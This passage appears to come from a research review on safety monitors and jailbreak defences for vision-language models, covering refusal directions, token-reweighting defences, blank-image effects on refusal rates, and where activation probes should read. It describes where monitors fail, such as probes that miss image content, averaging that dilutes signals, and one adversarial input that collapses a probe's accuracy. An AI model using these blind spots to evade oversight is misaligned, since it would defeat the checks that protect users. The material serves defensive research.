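| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% (1–12) | 21.7% (16–24) | 23.8% (25–35) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.1% (1–9) | 11.5% (10–18) | 13.8% (19–26) |

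In LLaVA-OneVision, the middle layers outperformed the early ones by 5.1 percentage points and the late ones by 2.1. In Qwen2.5-VL, they outperformed the early layers by only 0.6 points, or 6 attacks in 1,000. A difference that small could easily be chance, so it is a poor reason to prefer one depth over another. Changing the early layers' activations may work almost as well because it can remove harmful content from the image tokens before attention copies it to the text.

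The layers where the defence works best in LLaVA-OneVision overlap with the window where skipping layers does the most damage in the related LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, near layer 16. But Fu and colleagues measured attack success, not the movement of image information, so the overlap doesn't show that the defence works by changing fusion.

They also report that harmful and harmless inputs separated most clearly at layer 17 of LLaVA-OneVision. As in HiddenDetect, the harmless examples came from MM-Vet and the harmful ones from an attack benchmark, so some of this separation may reflect differences between the datasets.

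### Do directions learned from text work on images?

A refusal direction is easiest to compute from text, because researchers have many harmful and harmless text prompts. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, used a direction of this kind to defend against attacks with images. They computed it from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts. For each new input, their method, DTR, then gives every image token a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights $\alpha$ to minimise

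$$L(\alpha) = \frac{f(\alpha) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} + \lambda\,\lVert f(1) - f(\alpha)\rVert$$

Here $f(\alpha)$ is the last token's hidden state with those weights, $f(1)$ is its state with all weights at 1, and $d$ points from harmful to harmless. The first term pushes the state towards the harmful side, where the model is more likely to refuse. The second limits how much the state can change.

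Suppose an attack's hidden state has a value of 3 along $d$. Reducing the weights of a few image tokens lowers this to −1 and moves the state a distance of 5. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 3 to −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so DTR makes the change. For a harmless input, the same change might lower the value only from 3 to 2.8. The loss would rise to 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.3, so DTR would keep the original weights.

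Against the strongest combination of image attacks in the HADES benchmark, DTR lowered the attack success rate from 80.8% to 9.1% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 56.9% to 15.9% in a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. The second model's score for recognising what is in a picture stayed at 50.3, but its mathematics score fell from 29.2 to 23.8.

These results suggest that a direction learned from text can help with images, but the evidence is indirect. DTR reduces the influence of image tokens, which could weaken an image attack even if the direction were poorly chosen. Running it with a random direction would show how much the refusal direction contributes. AdaShield, a defence that changes the prompt and uses no such direction, achieved a similar 10.3% on the same attack in LLaVA-1.5. Jiang and colleagues show that their directions carry over between datasets and between categories of harm, but this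 does not show that they carry over from text to images.

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the move from text to images more directly by adding a plain white image to requests that never mention one. They ran 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones on 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all. The image clearly changed the overall tendency to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, raising it in 10 and lowering it in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it.

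For five of the models, they read a refusal signal at the last token. They used text-only requests to work out how this signal relates to refusals, then predicted how the blank image would change refusals of the harmless requests. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Actual change | Change predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Clean" version | −16.6 | −13.3 |
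| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Mixed" version | +15.2 | −0.2 |

The signal moved in the right direction in three models but did not reflect the change in the other two. On text alone, it separated refused from answered requests in Kimi-VL with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, so a monitor that works well on text may not work once an image is added. The two LLaVA versions share an architecture but differ in safety training, which suggests that this training affects whether the signal carries over. A blank image tests only the effect of having an image, though, and a harmful picture could move the signal differently.

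The text half of Fu and colleagues' defence gives a further comparison. These are attack success rates for Qwen2.5-VL when the defence used directions from the text tokens, the image tokens or both:

| Attack | No defence | Text directions | Image directions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV (text and image attacks) | 20.0% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench (mostly harmful images) | 36.3% | 26.7% | 17.5% | 8.7% |
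| Adversarial images meant to produce toxic text | 61.1% | 46.1% | 15.5% | 4.6% |

Text directions helped against every attack, but image directions helped much more against the attacks that relied on images. Random directions made almost no difference. The text directions came from text tokens in prompts that also contained images, however, so they may already reflect some image information. Directions from text-only prompts could do worse. (For LLaVA-OneVision, the paper gives two different figures for JailBreakV without a defence, 45.7% and 22.0%, which makes the size of the improvement there uncertain.)

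*Steering to Say No* (2026) also finds that images contribute only weakly to refusals in a steering method, and adds a separate image signal. It computes the difference between hidden states for pictures the model should refuse and those for pictures it should accept, then trains the steering to push in that direction. Directions can also fail under attack. *SteeringFrames* (2026) reports that the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B separated harmful from harmless requests with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but that one adversarial input reduced this to 0.55.

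### Which positions to read and change

The blank-image tests also show why it matters which tokens a monitor reads. When the image comes after the request, a monitor that reads only the request's tokens gives the same score with or without the image, because of the causal mask. Yet in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, the blank image clearly changed how often the model refused.

Zhang and colleagues then used attention knockout on Qwen3-VL-8B to find where the image has its effect. On 100 harmless requests, the blank image raised refusals from 46 to 82. When they blocked all later positions from attending to the image, refusals fell back to 55. Blocking only nine layers at a time gave these changes:

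| Layers blocked | Relative depth | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0–0.22 | −10 |
| 9–17 | 0.25–0.47 | −10 |
| 18–26 | 0.50–0.72 | −15 |
| 27–35 | 0.75–0.97 | +2 (not clear) |

In this model, a monitor at layer 9 would miss most of the image's influence on refusal, while one at layer 27 could detect nearly all of it. A defence can act earlier, at layer 18. There, the researchers measured the average change the image caused in the last token's hidden state, then added it to that state in text-only requests. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, while a random change of the same size lowered them to 39. Subtracting the image's average change from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Changing one position halfway through the network reproduced or removed about half of the image's effect.

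The experiments on the direct and text-mediated pathways did not involve monitors or defences, but they suggest that a probe on the question's tokens may detect image content the model is not using. In Qwen3-VL-4B, these tokens contained enough information to identify an object even when the last token took its answer from the image tokens. If a user photographs a kitchen table and asks what colour the plate is, a probe might detect a knife in the question's tokens and raise an alarm, although the knife has no effect on the answer.

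Second, the last token may bypass a change to the question's tokens. Suppose a photograph shows a homemade weapon and the user asks, "How do I make this?" The model has to choose between treating the object as a weapon and treating it as a toy, and "weapon" leads by 8 logits. After image information has reached the question, a defence erases the weapon from the question's tokens:

| Main pathway | Lead from image tokens | Lead from question tokens | Lead after erasing | Probability of "weapon" |
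|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Text-mediated | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the direct pathway, the model still treats the object as a weapon and may explain how to build it. A probe on the question's tokens would detect no weapon in either case, so the defence would appear to work. Researchers would have to check the model's answers, or swap the image tokens, to tell the two cases apart.

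Questions about relations mostly relied on the text-mediated pathway and recognition on the direct one, so a defence tested only on questions about relations could fail on requests that simply ask about an object in the picture.

For a concatenation model with a causal mask and the image before the question, the evidence implies these trade-offs:

| Position | What a monitor can detect | What a change there can miss |
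|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | Harmful content in the picture, but not what the user asks about it | Content that attention has already copied to the text |
| Question tokens before transfer | Only the typed request | Image information that arrives later |
| Question tokens after transfer | The request and some image content, used or unused | Content that the last token reads directly from the image |
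| Last token after most of the transfer | The request and the image content that has reached this position | Content that the model reads from the image later in its answer |
| Tokens of the answer | Harm that appears as the model writes | Anything harmful that it has already written |

The best position for a monitor depends on the model and the length of the answer. For short answers, it seems to be the last token's activations in the second half of the network, because information from both pathways has to arrive there. For longer answers, the monitor also needs to keep checking the generated tokens, since models can draw on the image again as they write. Native multimodal models may need monitoring at different positions. In Chameleon, for example, much of the image information passes through the end-of-image marker.

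### Probes in deployed models

Companies already use activation probes to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes read hidden states from one layer in the middle of the model to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks. According to *When Benchmarks Lie*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic also runs activation probes in production.

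Gemini accepts images, but the datasets that Kramár and colleagues describe contain text and code. There appears to be no public report on how well an activation probe in a deployed model detects harmful requests that depend on an image. Companies may have tested this without publishing the results.

One problem found with long texts could also affect images. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts. The selected probe, which takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, missed 3.0%.

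Image tokens could dilute an average in the same way. Suppose a prompt has 576 image tokens and 20 text tokens, and a probe gives ten neighbouring text tokens a score of 5 each and everything else 0. The average over the prompt is 0.08, while the highest ten-token average is 5. A window of neighbouring tokens suits images less well, because vertically adjacent patches can be far apart in the sequence.

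Reading a single layer is also risky if harmful images produce their strongest signal at a different depth from harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons got worse as they read fewer layers. Reading many layers could make a monitor less dependent on where a model combines image and text, but this needs testing on images. Researchers could present the same harmful request as typed text, as text in a picture, and as a harmless-looking question about a harmful picture. They could then add closely matched safe versions of all three and compare how many attacks the probe misses at the same false-alarm rate.
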